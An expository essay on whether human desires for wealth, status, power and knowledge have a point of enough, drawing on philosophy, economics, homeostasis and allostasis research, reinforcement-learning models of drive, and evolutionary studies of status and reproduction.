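# Do human motives have a point of enough? Homeostatic and insatiable motivation

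## What it means for a motive to be satiable or insatiable

A motive is satiable if some amount of its object is enough. Thirst is the usual example, since a thirsty person stops wanting water after a glass or two. The desire to earn money often seems different, because a person who already owns more than they could spend in a lifetime may go on earning as energetically as before. People have long asked whether the desire for wealth can be satisfied at some higher amount, and they have asked the same about the desires for status (the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person), power (control over outcomes that matter to other people, whether or not they give respect) and knowledge.

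"People always want more" can mean several things. It may mean that no sum of money would satisfy people, or only that a larger sum is always at least slightly better than a smaller one. It may also mean that people name a sum, reach it, and then name a larger one. These claims need different evidence, and simple arithmetic can help distinguish them.

### Three value curves

Suppose *v* measures how much a person values having *x* units of something. In the simplest model of thirst, *v* rises to a peak and then falls, because both too little and too much water harm the body. The formula *v* = −(*x* − 10)²/20 has this shape and peaks at *x* = 10. Physiologists call the amount at the peak a set point, the level that a self-correcting bodily system maintains.

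For money, economists often use a logarithmic curve instead, *v* = ln *x*. Each additional unit is worth less than the last but still adds something, a pattern called diminishing returns. On a straight line, *v* = *x*, every unit is worth the same. The table shows what one more unit adds on each curve. The scale of *v* is arbitrary, so only the signs and the trend along each row matter.

| Value curve | One more unit at *x* = 1 | One more unit at *x* = 10 | One more unit at *x* = 100 |
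|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at a set point of 10 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −9.05 |
| Logarithm | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Satiation is the point at which getting more of something no longer adds to the wish for it or begins to reduce that wish. On a value curve, it is the point where one more unit adds no value. The peaked curve reaches that point at 10. The logarithm never does, so a curve can have diminishing returns without satiation. Its last entry in the table looks close to zero, but every tenfold increase, such as from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, adds about 2.3 to *v*.

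A motive is insatiable if no attainable amount satiates it. The definition specifies "attainable" because a person who would be content only with a trillion dollars has a point of enough in theory but will live as if they had none. Value can also keep rising with the amount a person has but stay below a ceiling, as in *v* = *x*/(*x* + 10), where *x* is the amount and *v* is its value. A person with 90 units then already has nine tenths of the ceiling value, and an observer could easily mistake them for satiated.

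Price can also mislead an observer about a person's satiation point. In his textbook *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), Alfred Marshall imagined a man who buys 6 pounds of tea a year at 50 pence a pound, 10 at 24 pence, and 13 at 17 pence. If tea were free, Marshall supposed, the man might not care to use more than 30 pounds a year. His satiation point is therefore 30 pounds, but a grocer who charges 24 pence sees him stop at 10.

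### Three hypotheses

The regulation hypothesis, as it might be called, is that human motives mostly work like thirst. If so, a rich person who keeps earning must be responding to something other than a limitless wish for money, such as a fear of losing it or enjoyment of the work. The no-limit hypothesis is that some motives have a value curve that rises across the whole attainable range. The moving-target hypothesis is that every motive has a limit at any given moment, but for some motives that limit rises with what the person, or the people around them, already have. Different motives may fit different hypotheses.

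If people can say today how much money would be enough, and would truly turn down more, their wish for money has a limit today, which counts against the no-limit hypothesis. But researchers can't use a single measurement to distinguish regulation from a moving target, because both predict a finite answer. They have to follow the same people through a gain. If the wish for money works by regulation, people who reach their level will reduce their effort and keep it low. If the target moves, they may pause, but will then start wanting more, with a higher target.

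Whether a person can reach a moving target also depends on how fast it moves. Suppose a person who has *x* regards *a* + *bx* as enough, where *a* is a fixed amount and *b* is how much the target rises for each unit gained. If *a* = 50 and *b* = 0.5, the person reaches the target at 100. If *b* = 0.9, they reach it at 500. If *b* = 1, the target always stays 50 ahead, so the person is insatiable in practice, even though at any moment they could name an amount that would be enough. Evidence that the target moves therefore does not show whether the person can ever be satisfied.

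### Limitless desire from Aristotle to Russell

In Book I of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC and quoted here from the website Classical Wisdom, Aristotle distinguished two ways of getting wealth. The first supplies a household with the food, clothing and tools it needs to live well. No craft needs unlimited instruments, so Aristotle argued that a household's need for property is limited too, and he rejected the poet Solon's line that "No bound to riches has been fixed for man". The second way is trade for coin. A doctor seeks health without limit but uses only as much medicine as health requires, because the end limits the means. Someone who accumulates coin for its own sake has no further end to limit how much they seek.

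Aristotle explained this by saying that such people care about living but not about living well, and that because their desires are unlimited, they want unlimited means of satisfying them. This seems to assume the point in question, that desires can be unlimited. But later evidence can bear on his claim that the desire for a means should fade once the means has served its end, unless it has become an end in itself.

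In Book II, Aristotle comes closer to an observation. He remarks in *The Complete Aristotle* that two obols (small Greek coins) were once enough as pay, but once that sum had become customary people wanted more, and so on without end. He attributes this to the nature of desire. The passage is also an early description of a level of enough that rises with custom.

Thomas Hobbes went further in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), denying that there is any final aim at which a satisfied mind could rest. He described happiness as desire continually moving from one object to the next, and held that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. He then attributed to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die.

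People often quote that line without Hobbes's reason for it, which was that people cannot secure the power and means they have now without acquiring more. Even kings must go on securing theirs, by laws at home and wars abroad. He did not think that everyone hopes for ever more intense delight, or that nobody can be content with moderate power. On this account, much of what looks like a limitless appetite is a limited wish for safety among rivals who are also arming. Without rivals, some people would stop seeking more power, but not all. Hobbes added that once a king feels secure, a new desire follows, for fame, ease or admiration.

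Physiology later supplied the opposite kind of model, homeostasis. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926, and it now usually means keeping a bodily variable near a set value by correcting departures from it. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, show that Cannon thought more in ranges than in exact values. He gave the normal daily range of human body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3 °C, and that of blood glucose as 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. He chose "homeo", from the Greek for "similar", because the steady state allows some variation. A more accurate curve for such a variable would have a flat top instead of the sharp peak at 10. The picture of a thermostat with one fixed setting came mainly from the cyberneticists, who studied control in machines and animals in the 1940s.

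Cannon wrote about blood and temperature. Geary (2013), in *Curt Richter and the behavioral control of homeostasis*, credits Richter with extending the idea of homeostasis to motives. Richter's first example was the appetite for salt that animals develop after losing their adrenal glands. These animals correct a shortage through what they seek out, not only through what their organs do. If all motives worked this way, the regulation hypothesis would be true.

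Bertrand Russell (1950), in his Nobel lecture *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, argued that some human desires can never be fully satisfied. A boa constrictor that has eaten sleeps until it needs another meal, he said, but humans have some "infinite" desires that would keep them restless even in Paradise. He named acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He ranked rivalry above acquisitiveness, since many people will accept poverty if it ruins a competitor, and ranked love of power highest. He thought the pursuit of knowledge also comes mainly from love of power.

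Russell distinguished the desire for power from the desire for glory. His purest example of someone who wanted power without glory was Baron Holstein, who controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. Holstein lived in a slum, turned down invitations to court and used blackmail only to get the policies he preferred.

The lecture's only evidence is stories, mostly about sultans, emperors and other people whom history remembers because they did not stop. The stories also support different hypotheses. Two Estonian girls who had nearly starved came to live with Russell's family, had plenty to eat, and still spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. That looks like fear of another famine, which is compatible with the regulation hypothesis. Kaiser Wilhelm II saw the British fleet and wanted a navy as good as his grandmother's, so his target depended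 on what somebody else had. Russell also claims that vanity grows as people feed it and that the experience of power increases the love of power. Both claims describe a moving target. He states the no-limit hypothesis outright when he calls satiety in acquisition a dream that people never reach and says that nothing short of omnipotence would fully satisfy the love of power.

### Unlimited wants in economics

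Economics students learn in their first week the premise that human wants are unlimited. OpenStax's *What Is Economics, and Why Is It Important?*, the opening of a free textbook, states that human wants "seem to be virtually infinite" while resources are limited, which results in scarcity. Eric Chiang's Macmillan textbook also describes a conflict between unlimited wants and limited resources.

Older textbooks were more exact. Marshall wrote that there is an endless variety of wants but a limit to each separate want. Ely and Wicker, in *The Law Of Diminishing Utility*, a chapter of an early American textbook, likewise held that wants taken together are never satisfied, while the desire for any one commodity is limited. They cited King Midas, who came to loathe the sight of gold. A person who has enough tea and enough hats can still have a use for money, because it buys whatever they want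 next. Bain and Bongiorno use "insatiable" in this sense in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (2024), where unfulfilled wants persist at higher incomes because new wants always replace the satisfied ones.

Marshall also conceded that avarice and ambition are often insatiable, and that a taste for good music grows with listening. He did not count these as exceptions to his law, because the law describes a person at one moment, and in these cases "the man is not the same at the beginning as at the end". He was stating essentially the moving-target hypothesis, sixty years before Russell's lecture.

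In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the social psychologist Paul Bain found that textbooks offer either no evidence for the modern premise that wants are unlimited, or anecdotes that take it for granted. He also quotes a journal editor, a professor of economics, who told him that the number of economists who believe in literal non-satiation is "very, very small". Bain concludes that the textbooks are dishonest. A milder reading seems fairer, because economists can do without the premise. Mankiw (2015) defines scarcity as a society's inability to produce all the goods and services people wish to have, which requires only that wants exceed output, not that they be infinite. The success of economics is therefore no evidence that wants have no limit.

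### Wanting more, working for more and being happier with more

Much of the argument about "enough" confuses wanting more, working for more and being happier with more, though the same person can do one without the others. The clearest test of whether people want more is whether they would take it if they had to give up nothing in return. Whether they work for more depends both on wanting it and on what they would have to give up. Whether they are happier with more depends on how their lives go once they have it.

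A person can stop working for money without ceasing to want it. Suppose someone values money logarithmically, earns $50 an hour and values an hour of free time at 0.001 on the same scale. With $10,000 in the bank, another hour's pay is worth about 0.005 to them, so they keep working. With $1 million, it is worth 0.00005, so they stop. They still want more money, and would pick up a $50 note from the pavement. Conversely, people who want no more money may keep working because they enjoy the job or the standing it gives them, or because their employer offers only full-time hours.

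How much people want something can also differ from how happy it makes them. Marshall wrote in a footnote that if desires and realised satisfactions could be measured directly, the two might differ considerably. Some desires are impulsive, especially those that come from emulation, others are mere habit, and many rest on expectations that never come true. Since he could measure neither directly, he used what people will pay as a measure of both. Neuroscientists now make a related distinction between "wanting" a reward and "liking" it, and Kent Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) treats it as one of the field's newer concepts.

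Different kinds of study therefore measure wanting, working or happiness. Surveys of how much people would like to have measure wanting. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, for example, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their ideal life. Records of working hours measure working, as do experiments that count how often a well-fed animal presses a lever for food. Ratings of life satisfaction at different incomes measure happiness. Studies of lottery winners are unusually useful because they can measure both working and happiness in the same people, but a winner who quits a job might still want a second prize. Similarly, if happiness stopped rising above some income, people who earned more than that might still want a raise.

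## Theories of bodily regulation: drive reduction, allostasis and learned regulation

The regulation hypothesis holds that human motives mostly work like thirst. If so, a good theory of thirst should explain much of human wanting. Physiologists and psychologists have proposed several such theories since the 1920s. All of them explain how an animal can have enough, and some also explain how a regulated appetite can keep growing.

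### The feedback loop

Negative feedback is the simplest way to hold a bodily variable steady. Suppose the set point for body temperature is 37 °C. A sensor registers the actual temperature, say 36 °C, and a comparator subtracts it from the set point to get an error of 1 °C. The error triggers a corrective response, such as shivering, which warms the body. In most models, the response is proportional to the error, so shivering weakens as the body warms and stops when the error reaches zero. The feedback is "negative" because the response opposes the change that set it off.

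Cannon applied this kind of explanation to a few variables that life depends on, including blood oxygen, blood sugar, temperature and blood pressure. He believed that the body's responses work together towards a useful end, and he called this the wisdom of the body. But he described the responses as reactions to disturbances that had already begun, and never discussed whether an animal might learn to prevent a disturbance.

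Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, distinguish the variables the body regulates from the actions that regulate them. Breathing, for example, is an action that regulates blood oxygen, and eating is one that probably regulates body fat. In experiments by the psychologist George Collier, rats readily changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit the conditions he imposed, yet kept a stable weight. Someone who looked only for a set point for meals would have missed the one for weight. Earning, likewise, might have no limit of its own but stop when the needs it serves are met.

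### Hull's drive-reduction theory

The psychologist Clark Hull turned the feedback loop into a theory of learning that dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. In his 1943 version, described in the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, going without food creates a bodily need, which produces a drive, a psychological state that pushes the animal to act. If an act reduces the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. Hull thought that reducing the drive, rather than the need, reinforced the act, because food takes too long to reach the cells. Psychologists usually thought of drives as unpleasant (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*), so they saw reward as a form of relief.

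Hull called the learned link between a situation and an act a habit. Its strength, *H*, grows with the number of rewarded trials, *N*, according to the formula *H* = 1 − 10⁻ⁱᴺ, where *i* is the animal's learning speed. In one experiment Hull measured *i* as 0.0305. At that speed a habit reaches half its maximum strength after about 10 trials and three quarters after 20. The animal's tendency to act, *E*, is then

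*E* = *D* × *H*,

where *D* is the strength of the drive. Hull subtracted a further amount for inhibition, such as fatigue.

Because Hull's formula multiplies drive by habit strength, a drive of zero produces no tendency to act, however strong the habit. A fully fed rat should not go to food even if it knows the way, nor should it learn a new route there, since it has no hunger for the food to reduce. This is a pure form of the regulation hypothesis. Hull also counted pain and fear as sources of drive, so he could have explained why a rich person keeps earning, but only by finding some other deficit or threat motivating the work.

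Hull revised the theory in 1952, partly because rats would learn to obtain saccharin, which is sweet but gives no nourishment. He now held that reinforcement came from easing the sensations that accompany a drive, such as hunger pangs. He also added an incentive term, *K*, which grows with the size of the reward. The formula became *E* = *D* × *K* × *H*, so a larger reward could now produce more vigorous action. But because the terms are multiplied, the formula still predicts that a sated animal, whose drive is zero, will not eat however much food it is offered.

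### Allostasis and the reply to it

In the mid-1960s the neuroscientist and activist Peter Sterling canvassed door to door in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland and noticed that many of the people who answered had had strokes. He and the biologist Joseph Eyer came to believe that social disruption raised people's blood pressure through the brain. In 1988 they coined the word "allostasis", meaning stability through change, for this kind of regulation. Sterling tells the story in his chapter of Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*.

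In allostasis, the brain predicts what the body will need and changes the defended values in advance, overriding local feedback when necessary. Preventing an error is more efficient than correcting one. For example, the sight and smell of a meal trigger insulin release before sugar from the food reaches the blood. Cannon himself reported that Harvard football players' blood sugar rose so high before a game that sugar spilled into their urine.

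Sterling's main example is one healthy adult's blood pressure, measured every five minutes for 24 hours. Each pair of numbers below gives the pressure when the heart beats, then the pressure between beats, in millimetres of mercury.

| Situation | Approximate blood pressure |
|---|---|
| First two hours | 110/70 |
| Dozing in a lecture | 80/50 |
| Jab with a pin | 150/70 |
| Sexual intercourse | 170/90 |
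| Sleep | 70/40 |
| Lowest hour of sleep | 55/30 |

In the morning the pressure rose nearly as high as during sex and stayed high for hours. Sterling argues that 110/70 was only the pressure that met the most common demand. He would have expected a set point to produce mild fluctuation around that level, with occasional jumps during arousal, but the pressure spent about as much time far below it as above it. The record is good evidence against a fixed set point but weaker evidence against set points altogether, because a set point that the brain moved from hour to hour would have produced the same readings.

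Allostasis also involves trade-offs between organs. Muscles use about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort. The heart cannot supply all of the increase by pumping harder, so the body diverts blood from the kidneys and gut, whose shares of the heart's output each fall from about 20% to 1%. It cannot divert the brain's supply, because a person loses consciousness within seconds if that stops. Sharing blood means that each organ doesn't need its own reserve, but the right supply for one organ then depends on what the others need.

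Appetite is also part of this regulation. Some of the hormones that raise blood pressure also act on brain regions that increase the appetite for salt, and eating more salt helps keep the pressure high. A person whose brain expects a stressful month may therefore want more salt even when they aren't short of it.

Defenders of homeostasis reply that the concept already included all this. Ramsay and Woods point out that Cannon's ranges allowed for variation from the start. By 1965, more than twenty years before Sterling and Eyer, the physiologist H. T. Hammel had described a temperature system with an adjustable set point. On this view, learned anticipation only makes the corrective response happen earlier. R. H. S. Carpenter concluded that allostasis adds nothing to homeostasis, while Sterling wants it to replace homeostasis as the core model of regulation. The dispute continues, and in *Beyond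 canonical homeostasis* (2026), Burggren and Wang list eleven terms for homeostasis and related concepts and treat allostasis as an expansion of the original idea. They add that animals sometimes leave a variable more or less unregulated. For example, a diving turtle's blood oxygen pressure can swing by more than 100 millimetres of mercury in a dive of nearly three hours.

Both sides accept that a defended level can change, so the choice of word matters little to whether motives have a point of enough. A change in the level does not prove the moving-target hypothesis, because the level can change for reasons unrelated to what a person already has. A fever, for example, raises the defended temperature, but reaching 39 °C does not then raise it to 41 °C.

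Ramsay and Woods describe how an animal's behavior can show whether a defended level has moved. An animal in a hot room and an animal developing a fever may both have a temperature of 39 °C. The first looks for somewhere cool because the heat has pushed its temperature above its set point, while the second looks for warmth because its set point has risen.

### Stability without a set point

A variable can also hold steady when no mechanism regulates it. Suppose someone eats 2,400 kilocalories a day whatever they weigh, and burns 32 kilocalories a day for each kilogram of body weight. Their weight will settle at 75 kilograms, where intake equals expenditure. If they start eating 2,720 kilocalories a day, it will settle at 85 kilograms. Researchers call such a level a settling point. No sensor compares the person's weight with a target, and their body does nothing to resist the extra food.

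Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, favour this model because a firmly defended body weight is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity. But *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* describes set-point, settling-point and mixed models, all derived from animal data, and reports no consensus on which one fits people.

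Even body temperature, the standard example of a set point, may not have a single one. When experimenters warmed one part of an animal's nervous system and cooled another, the animal's warming and cooling responses ran at the same time, which a single central thermostat should prevent. Armadillos exposed to −5 °C shivered until their temperature was as much as 3 °C above its usual level, whereas a single set point for core temperature should have stopped the shivering sooner. Ramsay and Woods conclude that many separate loops, each with its own threshold, raise or lower temperature, and that the familiar 37 °C is where they balance.

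The two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart mathematically, since one can often describe a settling system as if it were seeking its resting level. But they suggest different things about motives. A household's spending may stay level for years because its income does, and an observer could not learn from this how much the household would like to spend.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

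Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a deficit and why some foods reward without nourishing. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to repair the theory using reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given, but Keramati and Gutkin define it as the fall in drive that an outcome produces, where drive measures distance from the set point.

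In a simplified case, the body regulates one variable, say stored energy, with a set point of 100, and the drive is the squared distance from that point. At a level of 60, the drive is 40², or 1,600. A portion of food that adds 10 units raises the level to 70 and lowers the drive to 30², or 900. The portion's value is the reduction in drive, which is 700. The same portion is worth less to an animal with more stored energy.

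| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Value of a portion of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The total reward available is limited as well. Starting from 60, four portions bring rewards of 700, 500, 300 and 100, which add up to the original drive of 1,600. The animal can't gain more by starving itself and then eating again. It loses 100 in reward by falling from 100 to 90, and the next portion only restores that. If the animal also values later rewards less than immediate ones, as Keramati and Gutkin assume, it ends up worse off. They prove that, with such discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time. An agent can therefore seek as much reward as possible and still have a point of enough.

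In the full model, several needs compete. One version raises each shortfall to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With only one need, this gives the squares above. If the animal at level 60 is also 40 units short of water, the value of the portion of food falls from 700 to about 427. This fits the observation that hunger reduces animals' interest in sex.

Learning explains how an animal can act before a deficit exists. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because the signal had come to trigger warming in advance. In the model, a simulated agent learns to warm up early because this prevents a larger deviation later and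 so earns more reward overall.

Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates nourishment from taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water piped into the stomach, though both quenched their thirst. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin. If a mouthful tastes like a portion of 10, an animal at level 60 gets a reward of 700. Its level stays at 60, so the next mouthful gives a reward of 700 too. Until the animal learns that the taste is misleading, hunger gives it no reason to stop. A motive with an ordinary set point can therefore look insatiable if what the animal pursues never changes the regulated variable.

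To account for very tasty foods that do nourish, Keramati and Gutkin further assume a bonus to the reward that does not depend on the drive. With a bonus of 300 in the simplified case, a portion at level 100 is worth 200 instead of −100, so the animal keeps eating. At level 110 the next portion is worth exactly zero, so the animal overeats but still stops.

That result depends on squaring the distance. If the drive were the plain distance from 100, each portion beyond the set point would raise it by the same 10 units, and any bonus above 10 would keep the animal eating without limit. Extra pleasure can therefore move the point of enough or remove it, depending on how quickly the discomfort of excess grows.

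### How regulation can escalate

A regulated system can also need more and more if each correction shifts the level from which the next one starts. *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (Koob and Le Moal, 2001) describes addiction this way. Its account builds on Richard Solomon and John Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which a drug first produces a pleasant effect and the brain then counteracts it with an unpleasant one. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* explains that the unpleasant effect starts and fades slowly and grows with repeated use, while the pleasant effect weakens.

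Suppose each dose of a drug lifts a user's mood by 10 points but leaves their usual mood 1 point lower. The first dose takes them from 0 to 10, the sixth from −5 to 5, and the eleventh from −10 to 0. By then the user needs the drug just to feel normal, and would need a dose twice as strong to feel as good as the first time. After the first, each dose corrects a real deficit but makes the next one larger. Koob and Le Moal call this an allostatic state, because mood stabilises around a new, lower level instead of returning to the old one.

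Berridge objects that addiction often outlasts withdrawal and that low dopamine activity does not reduce pleasure. The first objection is less damaging to Koob and Le Moal's theory than to simpler theories of withdrawal, because they proposed a lasting change in mood partly to explain why people relapse long after they quit. The second is more serious. Berridge proposes instead that drugs make the brain's dopamine systems more sensitive to drug cues, so that wanting grows even if pleasure does not. He points to patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. At least 15% of them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, which typically decline when they reduce or stop the medication. A theory based on withdrawal would predict that the compulsions get worse. Wanting can therefore escalate in addiction, but a shifting mood level may not be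 the main reason.

Sterling extends the idea of escalation from drugs to ordinary consumption. His review *Allostasis* (2012) argues that evolution made anxieties persistent and pleasures brief, so that an animal that has met one need soon turns to the next. In *Predictive regulation and human design* (2018), he adds that the brain releases a pulse of dopamine when something turns out better than expected, which people feel as a moment of satisfaction. Foragers got such surprises from many sources, including hunting, music, rest after effort and the slow improvement of a skill. He argues that modern work and comfort have removed much of this variety. A supermarket, for example, holds few surprises because shoppers know what is in every aisle. The main surprise left is a larger amount, and once people expect that amount, it takes a still larger one to surprise them.

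Sterling's argument would explain why people with plenty keep wanting more, but only if people seek the pulse of dopamine for its own sake. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent seeks reward, not surprise. When a reward becomes fully predictable, the surprise disappears but the reward keeps its value, so the agent keeps choosing it and has no pressure to find a bigger one. Berridge's evidence that dopamine does not produce pleasure also counts against the assumption that people seek the pulse itself. Sterling notes that obesity is most common in the most unequal countries and among the least educated Americans, whose lives he thinks offer fewer kinds of reward. But cheaper food or greater stress could produce the same pattern. A better test would be to give people more varied and demanding activities and see whether they consume less.

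### What theory alone can establish

These models show that an agent can try to maximize reward without being insatiable, and that a system that corrects deficits will not necessarily stabilize. They cannot show which human motives have set points. Anyone can propose a set point for wealth, infer its level from where people stop earning, use it to explain why they stopped, and claim that it moved if they start again.

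Physiologists can escape this circle for blood oxygen because they have found the sensors in the carotid arteries of the neck and can measure oxygen separately from breathing. None of these theories identifies a comparable sensor for wealth, status or power. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, money can acquire value by predicting things that reduce drives. The desire for money should then fade once a person's needs are secure, but the theory does not specify how much money a person needs to feel secure about the next forty years.

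The comparison between the hot room and the fever suggests instead measuring the direction of people's effort after a windfall has lifted them above whatever level of wealth they had been defending.

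## Evolutionary models of why some appetites might have no limit

Evolutionary theorists study the desires for wealth, status and power by asking which appetites would have helped people's ancestors leave descendants, and whether an appetite with a limit would have helped more than one without.

### From relative fitness to limitless appetite

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when its carriers leave more surviving descendants than others in the population do. No number of children is enough in itself, because other family lines can always have more. A line with four surviving children per couple becomes a larger share of the population if the average is three, but a smaller share if the average is five.

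This doesn't yet show that any appetite lacks a limit. Thirst evolved under the same competition, and it stops because an animal that kept drinking would have harmed itself. Selection should have favoured an appetite that stops at the point where more of a thing brought no extra descendants, or one that doesn't stop if there was no such point.

An appetite should have a limit if any surplus is soon lost, but it may have none if the surplus lasts. Extra water soon stops helping because the body can store so little of it. Extra food helps for longer because the body stores it as fat. Allies may help for longer still, since even a tenth ally can decide a fight or feed a sick man's family, and may still return a favour years later. Grain, cattle and land also last, and their owner can trade them for other things.

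The fact that money can be stored explains the wish for it less well than it seems to. *Polygyny without wealth*, a study of BaYaka foragers in central Africa, points out that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for more than 90% of their history, moving often and accumulating no material goods. Foragers could still build up goodwill. Among the BaYaka, men who were more popular in experimental gift games were more likely to have several wives. If a limitless appetite evolved in that period, it was probably for allies or esteem, and people would have come to want wealth as a way of getting them.

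Unlike goodwill, rank also has an upper limit. In a band of thirty adults, the highest-ranked person can guard that position or look for a larger group to lead, but cannot rise any higher in the band.

### Rayo and Becker's moving benchmark

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, attribute endless striving to the limits of the brain. They model evolution as an employer designing a bonus scheme. The worker is a forager who surveys the forest, picks a route and brings home an amount of fruit that depends partly on luck. Her happiness depends on how much fruit she gets, and she picks the route she expects to make her happiest. Rayo and Becker ask which link between fruit and happiness would lead her to bring home the most fruit.

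If a forager's happiness had no bounds and she could perceive it perfectly, any rule that made happiness rise with the harvest would be enough to guide her choice of route. Rayo and Becker add two restrictions. Happiness must stay between a minimum and a maximum, set at 0 and 1, because a brain has a finite number of neurons. The forager also cannot tell two routes apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount, so she picks between them at random.

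Suppose a forager can take route A, which yields 10 kilograms of fruit on average, or route B, which yields 9. Daily yields on each route follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and she cannot notice a difference in expected happiness below 0.05. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilograms, most of that range would cover harvests that never happen. Her expected happiness would be 0.10 for route A and 0.09 for route B, a difference too small for her to notice, so she would take the worse route half the time.

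If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold, the happiness she expects from a route equals her chance of reaching that threshold.

| Threshold | Expected happiness, route A | Expected happiness, route B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.017 |
| 10 kg | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| 15 kg | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Of these three thresholds, only 10 kilograms lets her see that route A is better. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best possible link, and that as her perception gets finer, the best threshold approaches the harvest she would expect from her best choice.

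If she moves to a richer forest, where the routes yield 20 and 19 kilograms, she would pass the old threshold of 10 kilograms almost every day on either route and feel equally happy with both, so it would no longer help her choose. Raising the threshold to 20 restores the difference of 0.191 in average happiness between the routes. Her average happiness on the better route is then 0.5, the same as before, although she brings home twice as much fruit.

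The benchmark therefore has to follow whatever predicts her harvest. If her skill persists from one week to the next, apart from random shocks, the best predictor is last week's harvest. If everyone in the band shares the same weather, other people's harvests are informative too. With both influences, Rayo and Becker derive this rule:

benchmark = own last harvest + (peers' average now − peers' average last time).

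Suppose she gathered 10 kilograms last week, when her peers averaged 8, and her peers average 11 this week. Her benchmark this week is 13, because the peers' increase of 3 kilograms suggests a good week for fruit. If she gathers 10 again and her peers stay at 11, next week's benchmark falls back to 10. She is hurt by a neighbour's new success, but not by having a neighbour who has always been richer.

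The model describes a shifting benchmark for happiness, though it is easy to mistake for a model of unlimited desire. A forager who expected 10 kilograms is exactly as happy with a harvest of 15 as with one of 30. (If extreme feelings strain the body, Rayo and Becker get a smooth S-shaped curve instead, on which 30 feels slightly better than 15.) The benchmark updates without end, falling after bad luck as well as rising after good luck.

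A forager might gather less on good days to keep her benchmark low. Rayo and Becker offer two reasons why she wouldn't. She may not see the advantage, because people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt. Or the benchmark may depend on what she could have gathered, so gathering less would not lower it.

Some evidence on mood fits the model. In a gambling task that *Subjective functions* (2025) cites, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent results were better or worse than expected. But Rayo and Becker use a single signal for both choosing and enjoying, whereas Berridge's work on addiction suggests that wanting can grow when pleasure does not. In the basic model, choosing the better route also takes the forager no extra effort, so the model can explain why she tries to do well every day, but not whether she should work longer or go home and rest.

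### Whether rank pays in offspring

If appetites for rank and wealth have no limit because more rank and wealth always brought more descendants, high-ranking people should have more children. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies. They counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as measures of status, and compared them with outcomes such as number of wives, births and surviving children. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of modern contraception and medicine.

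Men with higher status tended to have greater reproductive success, with an effect size of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). This is roughly equal to a correlation of 0.19, so status statistically accounts for about 3.5% of the differences in reproductive success between men. The same method gave an effect size of 0.80 for male rank and mating success in other primates, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers several outcomes besides mating.

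Status did not matter less among foragers, although von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected that it might, since foragers tend to be more egalitarian. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, and the differences were not statistically significant. Status may therefore have increased reproductive success before anyone owned fields or herds. The effect of status on the number of surviving children was roughly a third smaller in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones.

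Most results for females come from other species. Shivani and colleagues combined 444 results from 86 mammal species and found that high-ranking females consistently reproduced more successfully, though they warn that publication bias may have inflated the effect.

A positive correlation between men's wealth and their number of children cannot show whether the benefit ever runs out, because it could arise even if the richest men had no more children than men in the middle. Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2018), in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, come closer to measuring how the benefit changes as wealth rises, using 11,813 records from 29 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and English people of the 1800s. For a man with a given number of wives, 1% more land, cattle or similar wealth went with about 0.08% more reproductive success. At that rate, a man who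 would have had five children could expect six if he were ten times as rich.

Additional wives also brought more children in almost every population, but usually with diminishing returns, even after accounting for wives sharing their husband's wealth. By this model, two rich men would have more wives between them than one man with their combined fortune. The returns diminish without satiation, as in the logarithmic value curve for money. However, Ross and colleagues fitted a formula in which the return to wealth can shrink but cannot fall to zero at a particular amount, so their estimate could not have revealed a plateau.

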